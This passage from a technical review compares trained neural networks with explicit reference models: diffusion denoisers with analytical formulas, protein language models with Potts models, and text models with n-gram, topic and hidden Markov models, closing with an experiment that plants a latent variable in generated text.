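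Dodson and colleagues explain each end of the range differently. At high noise, the posterior is spread over many training images, and the optimal denoiser is almost a linear function that depends only on broad statistics. In the two-point example at σ = 5, the exact solution maps a noisy value of 5 to 0.197, and the denoiser for the normal distribution maps it to 0.192. At low noise, the noisy training images stay so close to the originals that they cover little of the space, and training hardly constrains what the network does elsewhere. The middle of the range is the only part where the posterior is concentrated and the noisy images also cover much of the space. Training the network less on these middle noise levels reduced copying without spoiling the images.

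### How well the formulas predict networks

Several groups have proposed denoisers that they can write down without training a network. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) shows that the main ones are versions of a single formula, which averages training images using posterior weights. The versions differ in how much they weight each pixel when comparing a noisy image with a training image, how they combine overlapping estimates, and which images they average over. Kamb and Ganguli use square patches. PSPC-Flex, an earlier method by Niedoba and others, bases the shape of each patch on the average sensitivity of trained networks, while Lukoianov and colleagues base it on correlations between pixels in the training images.

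All these methods either count a pixel fully or ignore it. Niedoba and colleagues allowed intermediate weights and tuned them to match a trained network called DDPM++. They also enlarged the set of images to average over by adding either mirror images or images that DDPM++ had generated.

They then compared each formula with a second network, NCSN++, using 1,000 starting noises per dataset. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, and the human faces (FFHQ) and animal faces (AFHQ) are 64 × 64. An r² of 1 means the images are identical, and a negative r² means they match worse than a constant would.

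| Predictor of NCSN++'s images | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another trained network (DDPM++) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Exact solution for the training set | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, locality only | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, locality and symmetry | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| PSPC-Flex | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
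| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Niedoba and colleagues, with generated images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The gap between formulas and networks is still large. On CIFAR-10, the best formula leaves 24% of the variation unexplained, compared with 7% for another trained network. The figures are 25% and 6% for human faces, and 32% and 15% for animal faces. On CIFAR-10 and human faces, the best formula has an advantage because Niedoba and colleagues tuned it to a network whose images closely resemble those of NCSN++.

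The Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, is the most informative row. It uses only the average of the training images and the correlations between pixels, and for the points −1 and +1 it is the function y/(1 + σ²). Levine and Weiss (2026) prove in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that a linear denoiser can only generate samples from a normal distribution, whatever the training images look like. Yet the Wiener filter matches NCSN++ about as well as the patch methods do, and slightly better than any of them on animal faces. An r² of about 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network combines patches, since most of that score could come from getting the large areas of light and dark right.

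Kamb and Ganguli's scores above 0.9 are harder to explain this way, but their baseline was the exact solution, which is easier to beat. Their results also depend on the network. When they tested a UNet with attention on CIFAR-10, r² fell to 0.77, while the exact solution scored 0.48.

*Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an r² of only 0.41 for Kamb and Ganguli's method on CIFAR-10, even against a UNet without attention. The two groups used different networks and numbers of steps, and perhaps different definitions of r², so their figures are not directly comparable. For the exact solution on CIFAR-10, Shang and colleagues report −0.40, while Kamb and Ganguli report 0.41 for a UNet.

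Shang and colleagues also made the first comparison on ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual formulas compare every noisy image with the whole training set at every step, which is too slow for ImageNet. Shang and colleagues used only the training images closest to the noisy image, and fewer of them as the noise fell, which made each step about 42 times faster.

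At 64 × 64 pixels, the formula's r² against a trained network was 0.51, or 0.58 when the category was known. Its earlier r² on celebrity faces was 0.84, though that comparison used a different network. We would expect this drop if local patches and pixel correlations capture less of the structure in varied scenes.

### Whether locality is the explanation

Lukoianov and colleagues question whether a network's architecture is the source of locality. In natural images, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so even the Wiener filter, which has no built-in preference for neighbors, gives them the most weight. The early agreement between diffusion transformers and local models is another reason for doubt, because transformers can use the whole image from the start.

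Levine and Weiss argue that neither account is sufficient. They trained variants of one UNet on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and started them from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers, produced new and fairly realistic faces. Adding a fourth, which widens the area of the input that affects each output pixel, produced mostly copies of training faces, and using two produced badly distorted faces. These results fit the local theory, but reducing the number of channels blurred the images without changing that area. Data statistics alone can't explain the differences either, because the training data were the same throughout.

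Levine and Weiss also trained networks without locality, in which every output depends on every pixel. With 1,000 hidden units, one per training image, the network copied its training images. With 500 or 100, it produced new images, though with less detail. A network can therefore avoid copying because it lacks the capacity for the exact solution. Adding locality to another simple denoiser was not enough to produce good new images. The experiments were small and the results were judged mostly by eye, but they show that even when a network's images match those of a local model, locality may not be what makes them new.

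None of these comparisons examines activations, so they leave open whether a trained network keeps a posterior over training patches.

### Objects and scenes

The latent variables in these models are the source image and the position of a patch. No explicit generative model of ordinary pictures covers what a person would describe in a photograph, such as a dog, its pose and the direction of the light. The formulas can predict parts of an image without representing any object in it.

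Even as a model of pixels, a local denoiser may not be the ideal observer for any recipe for generating images. Its estimate for each pixel is the exact posterior mean given that pixel's own patch, but *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the estimates for overlapping patches need not fit together into an exact model of whole images.

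Purely local models do not coordinate distant regions of an image, which *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling* (2026) describes as a fundamental limitation. When Shang and colleagues used one earlier formula to generate pictures of a tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, it produced collages with stray human hands. Kamb and Ganguli found that a UNet with attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that their formula predicted, but they have no quantitative theory of how attention does this. Niedoba and colleagues note that most images in their datasets show a single subject, and that more complex images may need further advances.

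In *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (2026), researchers tried to measure long-range structure in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a deployed text-to-image model. At each step of generation, they ran the same weights twice, once with normal attention and once with each image token's attention to other image tokens limited to a 15 × 15 neighborhood. The difference between the two predictions indicates how much the model uses distant parts of the picture.

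A short text description reduced this difference by 20.7%, a medium-length one by 23.4% and a long one by 24.4%. This is consistent with a scene's contents acting as a common cause of its parts, like the root of a tree in an artificial grammar. When the model is given a description of those contents, distant regions provide less additional information. But most of the difference remained even with the long description, and the limited version only roughly approximates an exact local denoiser.

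## Protein sequence models compared with evolutionary statistics

Proteins are natural data, like photographs, but biologists had an explicit probabilistic model of them before anyone built language models for protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists write each of the 20 kinds of amino acid as a letter. Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family and usually keep a similar shape even after many of their amino acids have changed. Biologists line up the members of a family in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one protein in each row and matching positions in each column.

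### The Potts model

Researchers usually fit a separate Potts model to each alignment. It gives a sequence s of length L the probability

P(s) ∝ exp[Σ h_i(s_i) + Σ J_ij(s_i, s_j)]

The first sum runs over positions and the second over pairs of positions. The fields h_i describe which amino acids position i favors on its own, and the couplings J_ij describe which combinations positions i and j favor together. The review *Modeling Protein Evolution with Generative Models* (Bisardi, Di Bari and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of this model on proteins back almost twenty years.

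Suppose two positions touch in the folded protein, and each holds either K, which is positively charged, or E, which is negatively charged. Opposite charges attract, so the pairs KE and EK have a coupling of 1, and all other parameters are zero. KE and EK then have a probability of 0.366 each, and KK and EE 0.134 each. K and E are equally common at each position, so the constraint is visible only in the pair frequencies.

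Strong couplings suggest that two positions are in contact because a mutation that spoils the fit between neighbors is more likely to survive if another mutation restores it. Correlations alone are less reliable evidence of contact. If a third position has the same coupling to the second but none to the first, the first and third positions still hold the same letter 61% of the time. Fitting all the couplings together separates direct interactions from indirect correlations like this one.

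Unlike an urn or a hidden Markov model, the Potts model is a reference model with no latent variables, so it offers no posterior over hidden causes to look for inside a network. As a maximum-entropy model, it reproduces the frequencies of single letters and pairs in the alignment and otherwise assumes as little as possible. It gives an exact probability for a missing letter when the others are known, and most protein language models are trained to predict missing letters in this way.

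A Potts model also leaves out the sequences' descent from common ancestors. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (Lamanna, Mowlaei and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a map of the terrain that doesn't show the routes evolution took across it. The omission matters because the usual fitting method treats the sequences as independent. Suppose one ancestor had R at position 10 and V at position 50, another had Q and T, and each left 50 nearly identical descendants. The alignment would show a perfect correlation across 100 proteins, but they would amount to little more than two independent observations, and the correlation could easily be due to chance.

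### A layer of attention that is a Potts model

A Potts model has a separate table of 400 numbers for every pair of positions, although many contacts involve the same kinds of attraction. *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention* (Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) proposed "factored attention", which shares these tables across pairs. Each attention head has a map of which positions interact and a single table of amino-acid preferences. The coupling between two positions is the sum, over all heads, of the map's weight for that pair times the head's table. In ordinary attention, the weights also depend on the amino acids in the sequence. For a protein with 400 positions, a Potts model needs about 32 million couplings, while factored attention with 256 heads of the size used in the paper needs 6.7 million numbers.

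Bhattacharya and colleagues compared these models on 748 protein families. They ranked pairs of positions by predicted interaction and measured precision, the share of the top-ranked pairs that touch in the known structure. Median precision was 0.47 for Potts models, 0.46 for factored attention and 0.48 for ProtBERT-BFD, a large transformer trained on a database of unaligned proteins. A single layer of ordinary attention had lower precision.

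They also froze the amino-acid tables learned from one family and reused them for the other 747. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families. Families therefore share a lot of chemistry, which a Potts model fitted to one family cannot use. This may be why ProtBERT-BFD did better than the Potts model on families with fewer than 256 known sequences.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* that training one factored layer to fill in missing symbols is equivalent to fitting a type of Potts model by pseudolikelihood, a standard statistical method that finds the correct parameters given enough data. When they trained the layer on 3,000 artificial sequences from a known model, its attention map matched the true interactions. One layer of ordinary attention recovered them only partly, and three layers predicted better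 but spread the interactions over several maps. The equivalence holds for a layer designed to have it, so researchers need less direct ways to compare Potts models with the transformers that biologists use.

### Separating structure from ancestry

MSA Transformer, a network with 100 million parameters, takes a whole alignment as input and fills in missing letters. Its row attention compares positions within the proteins, and its column attention compares the proteins with one another. Some correlations in natural alignments come from contacts and others from shared ancestry, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

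Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, solved this problem by generating artificial alignments. They fitted Potts models to 15 protein families and used each model to produce two sets of sequences. They sampled the first set independently. For the second, they simulated mutations along the branches of the family's estimated tree, accepting or rejecting each mutation according to the Potts model. Both sets have the same couplings, but only the second has correlations from ancestry.

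They then tried to recover the strongest couplings from the artificial sequences by fitting a new Potts model and by using MSA Transformer. The scores below, averaged over the 15 families, give the probability that a strongly coupled pair of positions ranks above another pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences with a family tree |
|---|---|---|
| New Potts model | 0.94 | 0.71 |
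| MSA Transformer | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The Potts model did better than MSA Transformer on independent sequences, as expected, since its assumptions hold exactly there. Adding ancestry reduced the Potts model's score by 25% on average and MSA Transformer's by 12%. MSA Transformer's advantage did not hold in every family, and in one both methods fell to 0.54.

MSA Transformer's column attention suggests how the network accounts for shared ancestry. Lupo and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that used the attention weights to predict how many letters differ between two protein sequences. They fitted it on 12 protein families, and it also worked on three others. It did much worse with attention weights from an untrained network, so most of this information came from training. However, they did not alter the column attention to test whether the network's contact predictions depend on it.

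Another possible explanation is that MSA Transformer has learned what contact maps usually look like, which would help it ignore false correlations scattered across the map. Its predictions from the artificial sequences sometimes restored features of the real protein's contact map that the Potts model had partly lost.

### The dispute over higher-order statistics

A Potts model has parameters only for single positions and pairs of positions. Chains of pairs let it produce some patterns that involve more positions, but McGee, Novinger and colleagues (*Generative Capacity of Probabilistic Protein Sequence Models*, 2020) point out that it cannot represent an XOR rule like the one in the RRXOR process. A network that captured such patterns would contain information about proteins that the Potts model lacks.

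McGee and colleagues introduced a test called r20. It picks a random set of positions, finds the 20 most common combinations of letters there in natural proteins, and correlates their frequencies with those in model-generated sequences. The score is the average correlation over many sets of positions.

In *Generative power of a protein language model trained on multiple sequence alignments*, Sgarbossa, Lupo and Bitbol (2022) used MSA Transformer to generate protein sequences by repeatedly hiding letters and having the model fill them in. In 14 large protein families, these sequences matched the statistics of natural sequences for combinations of many positions better than sequences from a Potts model did. The Potts model was generally better at matching the statistics for single positions and pairs.

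Khatri, Levy and Haldane (2025), in *Phylogenetic Corrections and Higher-Order Sequence Statistics in Protein Families*, attribute this result to an inconsistent correction for shared ancestry. The Potts software corrected for closely related proteins during fitting, but the natural proteins used for scoring still included them. The Potts model therefore scored lower for lacking correlations that the correction was meant to remove.

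Khatri and colleagues repeated the test on two families after removing proteins until no two were more than 50% identical. The Potts model did better than MSA Transformer, and matched the natural proteins about as closely as a second sample of natural proteins did. It also did better when they kept similar proteins in the data for both fitting and scoring. MSA Transformer did better only when they removed similar proteins from the fitting data but kept them in the scoring data.

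This is good evidence that the earlier result did not reveal complex interactions between amino acids. It is weaker evidence that no such interactions exist, because the filtered samples had only 6,000 and 10,000 proteins, too few to measure rare combinations accurately. Part of MSA Transformer's deficit may also come from how researchers generate sequences with it. Even when given its own generated sequences as input, it failed to reproduce their statistics.

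More recent work suggests the opposite. Lamanna and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each sequence into a few latent numbers and then reconstruct it. On protein kinases, one of the two families that Khatri and colleagues used, these networks reproduced combinations of three or more positions better than a Potts model. McGee and colleagues had found that earlier autoencoders did worse than a Potts model. The kinase results are hard to reconcile unless they differ because the groups prepared and sampled the alignments differently. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) also cites work by Tsui and Aghazadeh, who recovered interactions among more than two mutations from the outputs of ESM-2, a newer protein language model.

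### Couplings in models that read one protein

ESM-2 receives a single protein sequence and no alignment, yet its predictions contain a lot of information about contacts. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) compared it with a Potts model in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They replaced each letter in a protein with every alternative and recorded how the network's scores for all letters at all other positions changed. They call the resulting table the categorical Jacobian. In a Potts model, changing K to E at position i changes the score for R at position j by J_ij(E, R) − J_ij(K, R), so the same procedure recovers the couplings J_ij, apart from constants that don't affect the probabilities.

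On 1,431 proteins, contacts predicted from ESM-2's table had a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for contacts predicted from couplings calculated from alignments with a fast approximation to the Potts model. The two sets of couplings were also correlated, and the correlation increased with ESM-2's size up to about 150 million parameters.

Zhang and colleagues then hid most of each protein to test how much of the sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They left two short touching segments visible and gradually revealed the letters next to them. For nearby segments, ESM-2 recovered half of the contacts once about 16 letters on each side were visible. Revealing letters at random was about a third as effective. In one protein, ESM-2 missed the contact with 13 extra letters on each side and fully recovered it with 14. Such jumps suggest that ESM-2 detects pairs of familiar segments and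 retrieves how they fit together, rather than storing a separate Potts model for each family.

Storage requirements are another reason to expect this. Zhang and colleagues estimate that storing the couplings between all pairs of positions in 20,000 families would take 261 billion parameters, while storing only about four contacts per position would take 4 billion. The smaller figure is close to the size beyond which ESM-2 improves little.

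Some of the precision may come from ESM-2 having seen the test proteins, or similar ones, in training. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, tested the model on 29 proteins that had no close match in a large sequence database and whose structures appeared after its training data was collected. Precision was 30 to 36 percentage points lower than on Zhang and colleagues' proteins. Thorstenson treats this drop as an upper limit on the effect of prior exposure, since the new proteins may also be harder to predict.

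*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) tested whether protein language models rely on the same information as a Potts model. The test renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a protein family, for example by writing every K as W. This assigns each column's statistics to new letters without changing their values, so a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment predicts the same contacts. The table gives the share of each model's original top predictions that remained after the renaming.

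| Model | All letters renamed at random | Renamed within groups of similar amino acids |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY, another single-protein model | 0.056 | 0.414 |

A larger ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters did no better under random renaming. Batra and Keluskar conclude that the networks match patterns of particular amino acids instead of extracting column statistics directly.

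The experiment shows that the networks don't compute contacts from column statistics alone, but an ideal observer might fail this test too. An observer who had learned from thousands of families that K and E attract each other would be right to use that knowledge, and renaming the letters would make it misleading. Factored attention with frozen amino-acid tables has the form of a Potts model, but it would probably fail for the same reason. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments with renamed numbers, by contrast, the names carried no information, so the transformers' failure was clearly suboptimal. A better reference model for proteins would combine the evidence in one alignment with a prior learned from all families, and include the family tree.

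### Sound and video

A Potts model also depends on an alignment, in which each column has the same meaning for every protein. Speech has no ready equivalent, because a word can start at any moment and take more or less time to say. Hidden Markov models avoid this problem, and engineers used them for decades to recognize speech, with each hidden state representing a segment of a speech sound. But the standard versions assume that successive slices of sound are independent once the hidden states are known. This is false for real speech, so a network that predicts speech well ought to differ from these models.

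The main difficulty with video is calculating the posterior. A program can render scenes and record each object's position and speed, so researchers can probe a network for the true values. But the ideal observer's posterior depends on every arrangement of objects that could have produced the same frames, so calculating it exactly is practical only for very simple scenes.

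## Why ordinary text lacks a reference model, and what has been used instead

A program that renders video at least records each object's true position, but nobody has a comparable record for ordinary text. Agarwal and colleagues gave this as a reason for building artificial tasks, writing that natural language "offers no ground-truth posterior".

An explicit model of English that gave the right posteriors would have to predict English at least as well as the best language models do. So far, people have built models that good only by training neural networks. Using a second language model as the reference doesn't help much because, although it predicts well, its latent variables are as hard to identify as those of the first.

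Researchers can write down simpler models of text, but all of them are wrong, which makes a mismatch with a network hard to interpret. The network may have missed some structure, or it may have learned structure that the reference model lacks. Modern language models predict text much better than simple explicit models do, so when the two disagree, the network is usually closer to the truth.

### Four difficulties

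Nobody has a complete list of the latent variables behind a text. Candidates include its topic, its grammar, its author and the author's mood. Even unlimited data might not identify them, because different generative processes can produce the same distribution of data. Pólya's urn, for example, can be described with or without a latent variable.

Even if researchers agreed that topic was one of the variables, they would have nothing to check a posterior against, because documents don't come with their true topics attached. Human labels help only partly. For example, the name of an internet newsgroup shows where someone posted a message, but the message may be about several things, and the name doesn't show how confident an ideal reader should be about the topic halfway through the message.

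A correct model might also be impossible to use. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers questions about how a text will continue, such as whether it will contain a certain word. Answering such a question exactly with a language model requires summing over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^150 continuations of 32 tokens.

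De Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary text, because it requires that reordering a sequence never change its probability, and "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have different probabilities. Aswadi and colleagues' method of recovering posteriors from sampled continuations therefore has no guarantee for text either.

Researchers have made progress by modeling only part of what makes up a text.

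### N-grams

An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a large collection of text. After "loved to", a 3-gram model gives each word a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed those two words in the collection. Such models capture common phrases and some local grammar. They have no latent variables, so researchers can compare only the models' predictions with a network's.

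*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers with a large set of n-gram rules. Each rule uses up to seven previous tokens, and each token is kept, dropped or replaced with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, while another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. That rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 79% of the time for a model trained on simple children's stories and 68% for one trained on Wikipedia.

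Part of this agreement comes from choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. Among rules that use only an unbroken run of the most recent tokens, the best match chosen this way agreed with the transformer 66% of the time on the stories. Always using the longest run that occurred in the training data, which doesn't require seeing the answer, gave 57%. Nguyen calls the rules a description rather than an explanation, because they don't predict which rule will fit.

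Nguyen's finding about training is more informative. The transformer's predictions first moved toward the rules in general. Later they moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer but kept approaching those that used six or seven.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) avoided the problem of hindsight by using one equation for all words. The equation predicts the log-probability a language model gives a word from the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. They fitted it separately to more than 1,400 saved versions of language models. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included two designs other than the transformer.

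The equation's fit peaked early in training, when it explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The fit then declined, most in the largest models, but stayed at 50% or more. On artificial tasks, a network usually gets closer to its reference model as it improves. Here the strongest models moved furthest from the equation as their benchmark scores rose, so their advantage probably comes from something the three quantities don't capture. A fit of 50% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two good predictors of English will give common words higher probabilities than rare ones.

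The language models also gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts did, which may be reasonable. If a four-word phrase occurs twice in the training text, and "play" follows it both times, the 5-gram probability of "play" is 1. With only two examples, a Bayesian would shift some of that probability to words that are common in general.

### Topic models

The best-known topic model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), has latent variables. Each topic is a list of word probabilities, and each document has its own mixture of topics. LDA generates each word by drawing a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. If "storm" has a probability of 0.02 in a weather topic and 0.002 in a war topic, its probability in a document that is 70% weather and 30% war is 0.0146. LDA captures what a document is about but ignores word order.

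Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (*Deep de Finetti*, 2023) argued that ignoring word order is acceptable for topics, because shuffling a document's words leaves its topic mostly unchanged. De Finetti's theorem might then apply approximately, and a network that predicts text well should infer the topic mixture. To test this, they fitted LDA to newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles, then trained linear probes to predict each document's LDA mixture from a language model's activations. The table gives the percentage of documents for which the probe and LDA agreed on the main topic.

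| Network | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

Training makes topics easier to read from the activations, but the network with random weights still reached 58% accuracy on Wikipedia with 20 topics, where uniform guessing would give 5%. A document's words reveal a lot about its topic, and random weights preserve some information about which words occurred.

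Llama 2 did about as well as GPT-2 despite being more than 50 times larger, as we would expect if LDA set the limit. The probe's score measures agreement with LDA, so a network that captured topics better would not score higher for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LDA is a stand-in and is unlikely to match the topics a language model actually uses. The test also covers only the topic mixture, not the uncertainty about it, so it doesn't show whether the network becomes more certain as a document goes on.

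In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers on artificial documents from a known topic model with five topics, which gave them a correct answer to compare with. In the easiest setting, the probe found the main topic 82.8% of the time and LDA found it 87% of the time. However, a simple model that gave each word its own vector and ignored context reached 85.8%. To check that the transformers had learned something about topics, they tested each one on documents from topic models it had not been trained on. The probes did much worse on these documents, which suggests that each transformer had learned how words group together in its own training data.

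A follow-up paper, *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), identifies three cases in which theory specifies what a network's activations should contain. For independent draws from a fixed source, they should contain summary statistics, such as the counts of red and blue balls drawn. For a process with changing hidden states, they should contain the posterior over those states. When there is a list of possible hypotheses, they should contain the posterior over those hypotheses. Ordinary text doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases.

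Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, apply topic models to one of the tools of interpretability. Their version of LDA produces a document's activation vector instead of its words, by adding up many small contributions, each in the direction of one topic, plus random noise. They show that the most probable topic strengths a for a vector D are those that minimize

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σ a_k

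where the columns of W are the topic directions, σ sets the amount of noise and β sets the penalty on topic strengths. A common type of sparse autoencoder minimizes the same quantity.

The derivation shows that the autoencoder assumes the strengths of different topics are independent once the document's mixture is known, which is doubtful for topics such as ships and war. An intermediate step also assumes that a certain parameter is large, but the final step sets it to 1, so the equivalence is looser than the title suggests. Estimating only the most probable strengths also leaves out the uncertainty about them. If Girrbach and Akata are right, researchers should treat a sparse autoencoder's features as themes in the data, and not expect each one to work as a separate control on the network's behavior.

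### Hidden Markov models of real text

A hidden Markov model takes word order into account, and its exact posterior is easy to calculate if there are few hidden states, but English needs many. Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, trained one with 32,768 states. A model that size would normally have to consider about a billion possible transitions for each word. Chiu and Rush reduced this to 65,536 by letting each word come from only 256 of the states.

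They compared models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 234 |
| Hidden Markov model with 32,768 states | 158 |
| Small LSTM | 118 |
| Large, carefully tuned LSTM | 66 |

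The hidden Markov model does worse than the best LSTM by 0.88 nats per word. In the urn game, a predictor that ignored half of its evidence after two reds lost only 0.013 nats. A reference model with an error as large as the hidden Markov model's cannot show fine details of how a network reasons.

Ordinary text lacks a reference model mainly because hidden Markov models have limited memory. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that, in such a model, the past can carry no more information about the future than the logarithm of the number of states. For 32,768 states, the limit is 15 bits. Remembering two random words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would take almost 27 bits, and each extra bit requires twice as many states.

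These models often use little of the context. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained hidden Markov models to imitate GPT-2 and gave them the beginning "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" hardly changed the predictions for the next word. They built a hybrid in which a linear map from GPT-2's activations supplies the probabilities of the current hidden state, and the hidden Markov model predicts the text that follows. The hybrid made "season" and "game" more likely in the "coach" version, and its perplexity on the next token was 60% lower.

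A pure hidden Markov model computes its state probabilities exactly with Bayes' rule, but the hybrid predicts better using probabilities computed another way. Exact inference in a wrong model can therefore be worse than a good approximation that uses more of the evidence. If a probe failed to find a hidden Markov model's posterior in a language model, the failure might be a sign of better inference in the language model.

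### Corpus statistics and the shape of concepts

Researchers can also work from a single measurable statistic, without modeling whole texts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses how often pairs of words occur near each other to try to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve.

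Their theory concerns word embeddings, which are vectors that simple models learn from such pair frequencies. If words i and j have frequencies P_i and P_j and occur together with frequency P_ij, the strength of their association is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

The association is zero if the words occur together as often as chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that the embeddings are approximately the main eigenvectors of the table of these values, scaled by their importance. An eigenvector is a pattern that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table.

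Four seasons are enough to show where the circle comes from. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. Apart from a constant eigenvector, which shifts all the seasons equally, the main eigenvectors are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). Using each season's entries in these two vectors as coordinates puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle. The same thing happens with 12 months if the association between two months depends only on the time between them, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve, with smaller ripples from the less important eigenvectors.

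The predicted shapes matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B, though the theory did not usually predict their overall size correctly. The theory's free parameters came from the text statistics, not the embeddings. The curve for years in the Wikipedia embeddings had kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about those years.

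Karkada and colleagues then altered the table so that months occurred together only as often as chance would predict, and the circle survived. They explain this with a small generative model in which the latent variable is the time of year and the probability of each word rises and falls with the season. If two words are each 1.5 times as common as usual in the same half of the year and half as common as usual in the other, they occur together 25% more often than chance, and if their seasons are opposite, 25% less often. Words such as "ski" and "beach" therefore carry enough information to put the months in order. Adding ten highly seasonal words to the 12 months restored the circle, while adding number words such as "one" and "two" did not.

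This model describes one aspect of real text and makes predictions that could have failed. But it predicts where a network places the months on average, not the network's estimate of the time of year at a given point in a document. The theory also covers only word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues had to leave "May" out of some calculations because of its other meanings, while Gemma can use context to distinguish them.

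### Planting a latent variable

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea, August 2026) works around the lack of a reference model by using a language model as the generative model. This "teacher" model writes ordinary text while a hidden variable that Jerpelea controls influences its word choice. Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for the planted variable, although the many other latent variables of English remain unknown.

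The teacher is Gemma 2 2B. Jerpelea picked eight directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on its activations. The directions were nearly at right angles, did not tend to be active together in ordinary text, and changed the teacher's predictions when added to its residual stream. At each token, the program steers the teacher by adding one of the eight directions to the residual stream, and the hidden state is the direction being added. The states are arranged in a ring, and at each token the state stays the same with probability 0.95 or moves to each of its two neighbors with probability 0.025, so it lasts about 20 tokens on average.

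The program draws the sequence of states before the teacher starts writing. At every token, it also recomputes the teacher's record of the earlier text without steering. Past steering can therefore affect the next token only through the text already written. At each token, an ideal observer can run the teacher eight times, once with each direction, and use the probability of the observed next token in each run as a likelihood. It then updates its belief as it would for an ordinary hidden Markov model.

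Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Two similar networks served as controls. One learned from text the teacher generated without steering. The other learned from text generated with the same eight directions and the same probability of staying in a state, but each change of state was equally likely to lead to any of the other seven.

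A linear probe on the main network recovered the ideal observer's eight probabilities with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The state that the probe rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Even the ideal observer makes many mistakes, because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. Some of the gap between the network and the ideal observer may come from the probe rather than from errors in the network's inference, because a linear probe can miss part of a posterior that the activations contain, as it would for the urns.

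The network trained on unsteered text had a low R², although its probe still predicted the state better than chance. The network trained on random jumps reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52 on the same documents. It was never trained on the ring, so most of the main network's success could come from recognizing the kind of text each direction produces. Recognizing this over several tokens is still inference about a hidden variable, but it doesn't require information about which state tends to follow which.

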